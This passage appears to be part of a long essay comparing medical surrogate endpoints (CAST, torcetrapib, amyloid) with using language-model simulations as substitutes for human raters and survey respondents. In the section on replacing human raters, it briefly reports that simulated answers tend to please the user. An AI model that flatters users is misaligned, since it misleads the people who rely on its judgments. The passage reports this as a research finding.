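The investigators continued with moricizine alone and got a similar result. Lane and Tinker (2017) report in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* that 17 patients died on moricizine in the first two weeks, compared with three on placebo. They also describe SWORD, a trial of d-sotalol, which steadies the heart by acting on a different channel in its cells. Deaths in that trial rose from 3.1% to 5.0%.

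The final CAST analysis did not establish what caused the deaths. A likely explanation is that encainide and flecainide slow the heart's electrical signal. In tissue that is short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and excite the muscle again, so a drug that removes frequent, harmless beats can also occasionally start a fatal rhythm. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, accept this explanation but argue that doctors have applied CAST's findings too broadly. About 78% of CAST's patients had had a heart attack in the previous month, yet doctors now avoid flecainide in almost anyone with a structural heart problem. The evidence for relaxing this restriction is mostly observational, and in one large cohort patients with obstructed arteries did worse on drugs of this type than on sotalol. Still, Karakasis and colleagues have a fair point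 that a surrogate's failure, like its validation, applies to a particular context of use.

### The dispute over commercial interests

Philosophers of medicine disagree about why doctors trusted the surrogate for so long. Jeremy Howick blames weak reasoning from mechanism, since doctors understood how the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats and assumed that this would prevent deaths. Bennett Holman blames the companies that sold the drugs. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, compares the two accounts and adopts Holman's for the sake of argument.

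Holman points out that Bernard Lown, the cardiologist who did most to promote the theory, wanted to treat only the minority of patients with severe arrhythmias. The wider use came later. Before the FDA approved the drugs, it held a conference with the companies to decide whether trials should count deaths or extra beats. Joel Morganroth, a cardiologist with funding from several of the companies, led the expert panel, and most speakers favoured counting extra beats, which was cheaper. The FDA accepted this surrogate, although some of its own staff said that suppressing extra beats did not guarantee a benefit. Companies then published the same study several times, paid sympathetic researchers to teach other doctors, and ran trials mainly to get cardiologists used to the drugs. Leefmann calls the outcome "manufactured certainty", an impression of agreement on a question that experts still disputed.

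Doctors' behaviour after CAST gives some support to this account. The three drugs in the trial worked similarly to others on the market, and the investigators warned against switching patients to those. Sales of one such drug, Mexitil, still rose by 45% in the following year. The argument is that doctors who relied on the mechanism should have stopped prescribing the whole class. But a doctor who still believed in the mechanism could have blamed the two drugs and looked for a safer one that suppressed the same beats, so the sales figures also fit Howick's account.

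Marketing helps explain why so many patients received the drugs, but not why the surrogate was wrong. An independent panel with the same data might have accepted it too. The recordings from dying patients and the association with sudden death were real, but nobody had a large trial that measured deaths.

### Torcetrapib

High-density lipoprotein (HDL) is called "good cholesterol" because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer developed the drug torcetrapib to raise it. The company's ILLUMINATE trial gave 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease a statin, either with torcetrapib or without it. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72% and low-density lipoprotein (LDL), the harmful kind, had fallen by 25%. Both changes predicted fewer heart attacks, but major cardiovascular events rose by 25%, and 93 people died on torcetrapib, compared with 59 in the statin-only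 group. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006.

Torcetrapib had effects unrelated to cholesterol, such as raising systolic blood pressure by about 5 mmHg. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* compares proteins in the blood of ILLUMINATE patients before and after treatment, and uses human genetics to separate proteins that might cause disease from those that only change along with it. It identifies 17 proteins through which the drug may have caused harm. Many more proteins also changed, but probably because of the drug's unintended effects.

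Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025) note in *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* that several trials have raised HDL without reliably reducing heart disease. If side effects were the only problem, a drug without them should have worked, so the surrogate was probably at fault as well as the drug. People with high HDL may have healthier hearts for other reasons, in which case raising it does little to prevent heart disease.

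### The surrogate paradox

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the arrhythmia drugs to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and patients with a better surrogate have better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse.

An invented example shows that no trick is involved. Suppose that 2% of patients die if their arrhythmia is suppressed and 6% die if it isn't. Without treatment, the arrhythmia disappears in 20% of patients. A drug raises that to 80%, but it also adds 4 percentage points to everyone's risk of death. With 1,000 patients in each group, the results are:

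| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia suppressed | 4 deaths among 200 (2%) | 48 deaths among 800 (6%) |
| Arrhythmia not suppressed | 48 deaths among 800 (6%) | 20 deaths among 200 (10%) |
| All patients | 52 deaths among 1,000 (5.2%) | 68 deaths among 1,000 (6.8%) |

Patients whose arrhythmias are suppressed are less likely to die in both groups, yet the drug causes 16 more deaths per thousand patients. It suppresses arrhythmias in 600 more patients per thousand, which saves 24 of them (600 × 4%), but its added risk kills 40. If the drug had added less than 2.4 percentage points of risk, it would have saved lives on balance, and the data on suppression would have been the same.

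This pattern occurred in CAST. The investigators later compared 1,778 patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress with 1,173 whose extra beats were hard to suppress. The first group had 41% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests, or 34% fewer after adjustment for age, medical history and other differences. A doctor who watched only treated patients would have seen those who responded to the drugs outlive those who didn't, and might have credited the drugs.

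The invented example assumes that suppressing arrhythmia protects people, but it may not. Heart damage may make both arrhythmia and cardiac arrest more likely, without the arrhythmia contributing to the arrest. Suppressing the arrhythmia would then prevent no deaths, and the drug's added risk would raise deaths from 5.2% to 9.2%. Statisticians call the damage a confounder, a common cause that makes two things move together although neither affects the other.

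Confounding can make a useless surrogate look almost perfect. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, give a simple model:

S = A + αX + noise

Y = −A + αX + noise

Let S be the surrogate and Y the outcome, with higher values better for both. A is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. X is a trait that half the patients have, such as a strong heart, and α is the size of its effect on both S and Y. Treatment raises S by 1 and lowers Y by 1 in every patient. But the correlation between S and Y is (α² − 1)/(α² + 5), which is 0.94 when α is 10 and approaches 1 as α grows, because X then affects both S and Y much more than treatment does. Choosing treatments by the surrogate would harm every patient treated, and a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the same correlation.

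*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging in advance whether a surrogate might mislead. They ask whether the treatment might harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate, whether confounding might explain the link between surrogate and outcome, and whether the treatment might change the surrogate in different people from those for whom it matters. For instance, a drug might suppress only mild arrhythmias that were never going to kill anyone. Answering these questions takes judgment, and a cardiologist in the 1980s could honestly have answered "probably not" to all three. The questions are more useful for identifying what a trial needs to rule out.

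### Prentice's criteria and the causal diagrams

Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, credits the statistician Ross Prentice with the first formal definition of a surrogate, in 1989. Prentice required that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check this with four criteria:

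1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate is associated with the true outcome.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

The last criterion matters most. It requires that P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. Once someone knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction of the true outcome. The drug in the table fails this criterion because, among patients with suppressed arrhythmias, 2% die on placebo and 6% die on the drug.

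The criteria are hard to apply. They require a trial that has already measured the true outcome, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Finding no difference in step 4 might only mean the trial was too small. Comparing patients with the same surrogate value also undoes some of the benefit of randomisation. In the example, the placebo patients with suppressed arrhythmia are the 20% whose arrhythmia went away by itself. On the drug, the patients with suppressed arrhythmia also include many whose arrhythmia stopped only with treatment, and these patients may have weaker hearts. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* also notes that a surrogate can meet the fourth criterion without any causal link between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome.

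The criteria are also strict, because few measurements capture everything a treatment does. Buyse suggests that they made people too pessimistic about finding good surrogates. A less strict approach estimates what proportion of the treatment's effect passes through the surrogate, from 0% for a useless one to 100% for a perfect one. This number is difficult to estimate and can be meaningless. In the example, suppression prevents 24 deaths per thousand, but the drug's overall effect is 16 more deaths per thousand, so the proportion is −150%.

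Thomas Fleming and David DeMets approached the problem through causes in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996). Their diagrams begin with the ideal case, in which the disease affects the outcome only through the surrogate and the treatment acts only on that path. They then show four ways to fail:

- *The surrogate is not on the causal path.* The disease changes both the surrogate and the outcome, so they move together, but treating the surrogate does nothing for the patient. HDL may be an example.
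- *The disease has several paths to the outcome, and the treatment affects only the one that runs through the surrogate.* The surrogate then exaggerates the benefit.
- *The treatment works by a path that bypasses the surrogate.* Researchers may discard a useful drug, as they might with an antidepressant that has no effect in the forced swim test.
- *The treatment has effects unrelated to the disease process.* The arrhythmia drugs and torcetrapib both seem to belong here.

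DeMets's *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials* reduces this to two requirements. A surrogate must predict the clinical outcome and capture all of the intervention's effects on that outcome. The diagrams are easier to use than Prentice's criteria because researchers can draw them before any trial begins, but researchers can draw only the paths they know about.

### Comparing patients and comparing treatments

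*Informed decision‐making* divides the methods for testing surrogates into two kinds. In the first, common in vaccine research, researchers try to establish the causal chain from treatment to surrogate to outcome. In the second, common in cancer research, they use past trials to test whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. The second kind can predict well even if nobody knows the causal chain.

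Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and their colleagues developed the standard version of this second approach, which separates two kinds of validity. A surrogate has individual-level validity if patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. Researchers can test this in any group of patients, even outside a trial. It has intervention-level validity, which medical statisticians call trial-level surrogacy, if a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Testing this requires many randomised trials that measured both. Each trial supplies one point on a graph, with the effect on the surrogate along one axis and the effect on the outcome along the other. A straight line through the points gives the prediction:

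effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + error

R² measures how closely the points follow the line. An LLM judge's rate of agreement with human raters on individual answers is evidence only of individual-level validity.

A surrogate can predict which patients will do better and still be almost useless for predicting whether a treatment will help them. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. Some patients receive drugs before surgery, and when the surgeon then finds no remaining tumour, the result is called a pathological complete response. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the risk of relapse or death of those without one (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But a treatment's effect on the rate of complete responses barely predicted its effect on the time before relapse or death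 (R² = 0.03).

Critics objected that the 12 trials were too few, compared very different treatments, and mixed several types of breast cancer. The objection has some merit, but even a value of 0.25, the top of the margin of error, would be a poor basis for prediction. Some critics also argued that the strong association among patients was enough to justify using the surrogate. Buyse and colleagues reject this, and the arithmetic of the paradox supports their view.

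They offer three explanations for such a gap. The treatment may have direct effects on survival, such as long-term toxicity. Confounding may link the surrogate to survival, since women with less aggressive tumours do better on both. And doctors may act on the surrogate. If they give stronger drugs after surgery to women whose tumours remain, those women may survive as long as the others, and the better initial treatment will show no survival advantage. In this last case the surrogate can be on the causal path from treatment to survival and still fail to predict the result of a trial.

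Other cancer surrogates have done well at both levels. For women with early HER2-positive breast cancer, the time until relapse or death correlated with survival at 0.90 among individuals, and R² across trials was 0.85, though that analysis left out one outlying trial. Using the surrogate could save years, because it takes about six years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, but about 13 for 20% to die.

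Intervention-level validity can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before a tumour grows once predicted its effect on survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials, with almost ten times as many patients, found an R² of 0.46. By then, doctors had more drugs to use after a tumour started growing again, so the timing of that growth had less effect on how long a patient lived.

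### The surrogate threshold effect

R² describes how well a surrogate has predicted outcomes across past trials, but a company with a new drug needs to know how much the drug must improve the surrogate before anyone can be confident that it helps patients at all. Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse proposed a measure of this in 2006, called the surrogate threshold effect.

Suppose that past trials of blood pressure drugs gave the line

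reduction in deaths (percentage points) = 0.2 × reduction in blood pressure (mmHg)

and that 95% of trials fell within 1 point of it. These numbers are invented. A new drug that lowers pressure by 3 mmHg has a predicted benefit of 0.6 points, but the range runs from −0.4 to 1.6, so the drug might cause deaths. One that lowers pressure by 8 mmHg has a predicted benefit of 1.6 points, with a range from 0.6 to 2.6. The threshold is 5 mmHg, where the predicted benefit is 1 point and the bottom of the range is exactly zero. In practice the range is wider for effects far from those in past trials, so the calculation is a little more complicated.

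If the trials had scattered by 3 points instead of 1, the threshold would be 15 mmHg. Perhaps no drug could achieve that, in which case the surrogate would be useless for this purpose even though the line was the same. The threshold therefore combines the slope and the scatter into one number that doctors can compare with the effects of real drugs.

A threshold based on past treatments does not protect against a drug with a new mechanism, which may have side effects that none of the earlier drugs had. Torcetrapib raised HDL so much that it could have cleared almost any such threshold and still have killed people.

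### Amyloid in Alzheimer's disease

The most contested surrogate of recent years is amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an antibody that removes the plaques, because it considered their removal "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. In one of two large trials, EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined more slowly than those on placebo, but in the other, ENGAGE, they did no better. Biogen, which sold the drug, discontinued it in 2024.

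The later antibodies lecanemab and donanemab removed plaques and also slowed decline in large trials, and the FDA gave them full approval in 2023 and 2024. The FDA based those approvals on how patients fared, so they do not show that it now regards amyloid as a validated surrogate. It has so far granted only accelerated approval on the basis of amyloid alone.

Chen, Hutchison and colleagues (2026) argue for amyloid as a surrogate in *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*. Biogen, which helped develop lecanemab, led the review. In trials of the newer antibodies, treatment groups with larger reductions in amyloid tended to have larger clinical benefits (rank correlation 0.78). Leaving out the high-dose group from ENGAGE raises the correlation to 0.84. Biogen's researchers attribute that group's result to a few patients who declined unusually fast and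 to lower doses than planned. They found these explanations after seeing the result, so 0.78 is the safer figure.

Amyloid shows the reverse of the pattern in breast cancer. Among individual patients, plaque removal correlates only modestly with slower decline. Chen and colleagues expect no correlation between plaque and decline in untreated patients, because plaques have largely stopped accumulating by the time symptoms appear. So a surrogate can be a poor predictor of which patients will decline and still provide some information about which treatments work.

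How well amyloid reduction predicts cognitive benefit is uncertain. In one lecanemab trial the correlation was 0.80, but with only five dose groups it could have arisen by chance (P = 0.10). Many of the points in the larger analysis come from the same few drugs, so they are not fully independent. Other teams have reached opposite conclusions from overlapping sets of trials. Ackley and colleagues pooled 14 trials and found that reducing amyloid did not substantially improve cognition, while Pang and colleagues corrected some of the data, added newer trials and found that it did. Nearly all the favourable evidence comes from antibodies given to people who already have symptoms, so it gives little reason to trust amyloid as a surrogate for drugs that work in another way or in people who are still well.

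### How well the surrogates in use predict outcomes

Surrogates are common, and researchers often assume they are valid. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis of 626 randomised trials in which 17% used a surrogate as the main outcome. Only a third of the trials that used a surrogate discussed whether it was valid.

In *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* (2024), Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues looked at 157 approvals of drugs that the FDA had marked as promising major improvements. Of the 105 that received traditional approval, which accepts only surrogates known to predict a benefit, 61 (58%) relied on surrogates alone. The FDA publishes a table of surrogates it may accept for each disease, but 22 of those 61 approvals used a surrogate that the table did not list for the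 disease being treated. The FDA required a follow-up study to confirm the benefit in only four.

These figures show how often regulators rely on surrogates. How often the surrogates are right is harder to count. In cancer, where the statistics are best, the record is mixed. Buyse and colleagues report that time to relapse has predicted survival well in several cancers when patients receive drugs after surgery. In advanced disease, tumour shrinkage and time to tumour growth have failed as surrogates for survival in most of the solid tumours studied. Mooghali and colleagues cite similar doubts about surrogates for other diseases.

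Even a good surrogate may predict only some outcomes. Ayupova and colleagues describe HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, as a validated surrogate for diabetes drugs, while *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* lists it among doubtful surrogates. Both could be right, because a surrogate may correlate with one clinical endpoint and not with others, as DeMets notes. Lower blood sugar protects the eyes and kidneys more reliably than the heart. Rosiglitazone lowered blood sugar, but European regulators suspended it over heart risks. Hormone replacement therapy lowered cholesterol in women after menopause, yet a large trial found that it increased heart disease.

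The case for surrogates is still strong, because patients also die while waiting for better drugs. A trial that takes 13 years instead of six delays a good drug for everyone who needs it, and keeps patients in the trial on a placebo or a useless treatment for longer. HIV is the clearest example of a surrogate that worked. The virus causes disease by destroying immune cells, and antiviral drugs stop it from multiplying, so the amount of virus in the blood, or viral load, is part of the causal path the drugs are meant to block. Ayupova and colleagues describe a fall in viral load as a reliable predictor of slower progression and a lower risk of AIDS. Researchers could therefore judge new drug combinations without waiting for patients to fall ill.

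Blood pressure is accepted as a surrogate endpoint for different reasons. High pressure damages arteries directly, and trials have shown that lowering it with several types of drug prevents strokes and heart attacks. Because these drugs work by different mechanisms, the benefit is less likely to come from some other effect of one type. In ILLUMINATE, a rise of about 5 mmHg in blood pressure was a better indication of what would happen to patients than a 72% rise in HDL.

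## The case for replacing human raters with simulated ones

Supporters of the validate-then-simulate position hope that language models can build a record of successful predictions, as blood pressure has, that is good enough for simulated people to replace real ones.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend this goal but list five faults in current simulations, all of which they consider fixable. The simulated answers vary too little, misrepresent some social groups, tend to please the user, come from processes unlike human thought, and may go wrong in new settings. For now they recommend simulations only for pilot and exploratory studies, but they expect wider use soon. AI developers already go further and train models on simulated judgments.

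### Predicting the results of experiments

The first argument is that simulated people predict how real people respond. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. A typical experiment shows some people a message, shows others nothing, and compares their opinions afterwards. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate a similar sample's responses to the same material, and used the difference between the two groups' average simulated answers as the predicted effect.

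These predictions were at least as accurate as human forecasts. Their correlation with the real effects was 0.85, which accounts for about 72% of the variation in the results. But the human results contain sampling error, which no forecaster could predict, and Anthis and colleagues estimate that the predictions account for 91% of the variation after adjusting for it.

GPT-4's training data might have included reports of the experiments, so Hewitt and colleagues looked separately at studies that were still unpublished when its training ended, and found a correlation of 0.90. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) asked models to forecast 889 effects from 39 papers whose results came out after the models' training data ended. Half of the best model's forecasts were within 0.054 standard deviations of the result, and the models did much better than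 a forecast of no effect. Vivalt asked for the effects directly, without simulating any participants, so the study shows that models contain a lot of information about how people respond, but not that simulating a person is the best way to use it.

Predictions can also correlate highly with real effects and still be far off. If every prediction were exactly twice the real effect, the correlation would be perfect. GPT-4 did overestimate effects by about that much, according to Bickley, an economist who reviewed the version of the study published in *Nature*. A developer could still use such predictions to choose the better of two messages, but not to decide whether the better one is worth its cost. Dividing the predictions by two would correct them only if the exaggeration were the same in the next study, and other researchers have found different amounts.

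*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) reports the largest replication, which repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with three language models. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model. They did worse on interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another (46% to 63%), and on studies of race, gender and ethics. The models' effects were two to three times as large as those in people. Where the original study had found no significant effect, the models produced one in 68% to 83% of cases.

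The first and last of these figures show that the models found a significant effect where people had shown none about as often as they reproduced one that people had shown. A significant result from these simulations is therefore almost no evidence that people would respond at all. The direction and relative size of the simulated effects are still somewhat informative, since Hullman and colleagues put the correlation between simulated and human effects in this study at roughly 0.5.

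Li, who co-wrote the study, offers an explanation in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*. People are distracted and differ from one another, while repeated calls to one model get answers from essentially the same respondent. Suppose a message raises agreement by 0.1 points in a hypothetical experiment with 200 respondents per group. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the difference is 0.1, and the result is far from significant. If simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, the standard error is 0.03, and the same rise is highly significant.

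On this account, some of the "false" positives are real effects that the human studies were too small to detect. Others may exist only in the model. Telling them apart would require repeating the null experiments with many more people. Effects that exist only in the model would be a practical problem for developers, because a simulated judge could produce confident preference labels for pairs of answers that people find equally good.

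### Predicting individual people

A model can predict the average response of a population without being able to predict any one person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, attempted the harder task of predicting individuals. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then took surveys and played economic games for real money, and did both again two weeks later. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript and asked it to answer as that person would.

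The best-known result comes from an early version of the study, in which the simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 85% as well as the people themselves did two weeks later. Supporters think this is the right comparison because nobody can expect a simulation to reproduce a person's answers more closely than the person can.

The current version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, includes the figures needed to interpret such a percentage. People repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Simulations based on interviews matched 69.4% of answers, and adding survey responses raised that to 72.8%, or 92% of people's own consistency. But predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone would match 59.3%, or 75% of people's consistency. Interviews alone closed half of the gap between that baseline and human consistency,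 and interviews with surveys closed about two thirds. Simulations based only on traits such as age, race and politics matched 60.4%, barely more than the baseline.

The detailed simulations also failed at one type of task, economic games. They predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did, and their own choices were closer to maximising earnings than the participants' were. People's descriptions of themselves may not reveal how they behave when money is at stake. In five experiments included in the study, even the best simulations exaggerated the typical effect almost fivefold, although they ranked the effects well.

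One reply is to train models on human behaviour instead of only describing a person in the prompt. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model (trained it further) on other participants' data. It reached 75.2% on the survey but still did badly on the games. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites SOCRATES, a model trained on individual responses to experiments. In studies it had not seen, SOCRATES's distribution of answers matched people's 26% better than its base model's did.

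The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice. For the tenth of participants held out for testing, Centaur gave the choice they made a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the specific tasks. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices better than Llama when the researchers changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a gambling task, or tested logical reasoning, which they had left out of the training data.

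Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, doubted that Centaur was responding to the tasks at all. They took the four tasks on which it did best and replaced the instructions with one to press J every time. A person would have done so, but Centaur largely didn't follow the instruction and still predicted the original participants' choices better than the psychologists' models in all four tasks. When they removed everything except the sequence of past choices, it still did better in two. It had apparently learned patterns in people's sequences of choices, such as how often they repeat a choice.

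Centaur predicted significantly better with the real instructions, so it made some use of them, and Liu and Ding say that their result does not invalidate the general approach. Supporters can add that a proxy only has to predict behaviour. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, which is a serious failing in a theory of the mind but perhaps not in a substitute rater. But raters also have to follow instructions. If a developer tells raters to stop rewarding long answers, people will try to comply, while a simulation that relies on past habits may keep preferring them.

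### How much human raters disagree

The second argument is that human feedback is a poor standard. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT, an early model to use RLHF on a wide range of requests, agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50% (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Some of this disagreement arises because individuals are inconsistent. Park's participants changed about a fifth of their survey answers in two weeks, even though the questions were about their own lives and opinions.

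An LLM judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with one another. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while people agreed with one another on 81%. A judge can do this without any special insight if it lacks the variation among individual raters. Suppose 84% of raters prefer the same answer in every comparison. Two raters chosen at random will agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), whereas a judge that always picks the majority's answer will agree with a rater 84% of the time.

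For many purposes, a simulated rater that sides with the majority is an advantage, since developers usually want the majority's view and would otherwise have to pay several people to label each pair. The objection is that disagreement is often more than noise. Two people may rank answers about religion or discipline differently because they have different values, and a rater that always sides with the majority erases the minority. Supporters reply that developers can simulate many different people instead of one typical rater, but it is uncertain whether the simulated minority would resemble the real one. Nicole Meister, a researcher at Stanford who studies how well models match the range of human answers, warns in Miller (2025), *Social Science Moves In Silico*, that models can "misportray and flatten a lot of groups."

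Human raters also make errors that adding more raters won't remove. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that people noticed fewer factual errors in answers written in an assertive tone. A simulated rater trained to match those people would learn the same weakness. This evidence supports replacing human raters only if the substitute has another source of accuracy, such as the ability to check facts, or makes errors that are easier to find and correct.

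### AI feedback in training

Developers can also point to models already trained this way. Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, had two stages. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers using a written principle, and rewrote them. The team then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model compared answers to produce the preference labels for harmlessness, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained with human labels for both, at a similar level of helpfulness.

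Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google made a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained models on the same tasks with either human or AI labels, and asked people to judge the results:

| Task and measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

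When people compared summaries from a model trained on AI labels with summaries from one trained on human labels, they preferred each model's half of the time. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. These results are better evidence than an AI judge's rate of agreement with human raters, because people assessed the models trained on the labels. But the results are old and come from short tasks that an ordinary person could judge.

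Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that some of the apparent benefit of AI feedback comes from a common setup in which a weaker model writes the example answers for the first stage of training and a stronger one, GPT-4, supplies the feedback. When GPT-4 wrote the examples too, training the model to imitate them often did as well as the whole procedure. This makes AI feedback look less impressive as a training method, but it doesn't help the case for human raters, because imitating GPT-4 doesn't use them either. Lee and colleagues had also found a gain when the labeller was no larger than the model being trained, which copying a stronger model can't easily explain.

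Since then, AI feedback has become routine at Skywork, Anthropic and other companies. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model that compares its own answers using written criteria when a task has no checkable answer. The developers keep improving the model as a judge with results from tasks that do have checkable answers. This gives the judge a source of accuracy other than imitating raters, although skill at judging mathematics may not carry over to judging tact.

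The wide use of AI feedback shows that it is cheap and produces models that sell. It is weaker evidence that nothing is lost by dropping human labels, since a developer who has stopped collecting them may have no way to notice. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a mix of human and AI labels in *Hybrid Preferences*. They trained a program to predict which comparisons would benefit most from a human label and sent only those to people. The mix produced better reward models than either human or AI labels alone. If that holds for newer models, developers can replace most human labels, but they need to know which ones.

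### Simulating public deliberation

The last argument is that simulation could supply judgments that nobody could collect in sufficient numbers. Hullman and colleagues list several that researchers have proposed to simulate, including the views of small or hard-to-reach groups, answers to questionnaires too long for a person to finish, and the attitudes of people in the past. For AI, the most important example is what the public would think after careful discussion, because a chatbot receives too many questions involving values for any society to discuss each one.

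Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed a solution in *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023). It works roughly as follows:

1. Developers recruit small groups of people who together represent the public, and have them discuss questions about values, with AI systems to help them understand the issues.
2. They record the discussions and conclusions, and train a language model to imitate them.
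3. When a new question arises, the model simulates a discussion among a similarly varied group.
4. The developers use the conclusion to decide how their AI systems should respond.

The people in step 1 would hear other views in their groups and have time to change their minds, whereas the raters who provide ordinary preference labels usually decide quickly and alone. If the imitation were good, an AI system could draw on considered public opinion on any question, at almost no cost.

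The simulation would be hardest to check where it would be most useful, because nobody would have held a real discussion to compare it with. It would also have to predict how people change their minds, which is harder than predicting their current opinions. Some people would object even to an accurate simulation, because they think the public has a right to take part in such decisions. Bickley makes the related point that respondents in simulated polls have no real stake in the issue.

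A supporter of Leike's plan could answer the first two points by holding real discussions on a random sample of the simulated questions and publishing how the results differ. The third is harder to answer, but the realistic alternative may be to let a few employees of an AI company decide, which gives the public even less say.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a more modest version in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Groups of people in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the group might accept, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used these simulated votes to choose a winner. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But the participants had supplied the opinions, and they could criticise the winning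 statement before the system revised it. Leike's plan would remove that chance to object from almost every decision.

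## The case against replacing them

Leike's plan assumes that a model that imitates real discussions well will also accurately predict discussions nobody has held. Opponents of replacement, who would still use simulations for exploratory work, think no record of past matches between simulated and real discussions can justify this assumption.

### The same answers for different reasons

If a model and a person give the same answer for different reasons, a small change to the question may lead them to different answers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested this on moral judgments. Dillion and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. Schröder's team took 30 of the scenarios and changed the meaning of each by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter.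 Three of the pairs follow, with average ratings from people and from GPT-4. A negative rating means that the action was judged immoral.

| What "Person X" did | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Closed the elevator door on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closed the elevator door on an elderly mosquito | 1.22 | −3.28 |
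| Broke a wounded combatant's hand to gain information | −2.30 | −3.94 |
| Took a wounded combatant's hand to gain information | −1.16 | −2.59 |

GPT-4 rated the shave as almost as wrong as the humiliation. Its ratings did change when "broke" was replaced with "took", and by slightly more than people's did, so it wasn't simply ignoring meaning. But the correlation of 0.95 couldn't be used to predict which changes a model would miss.

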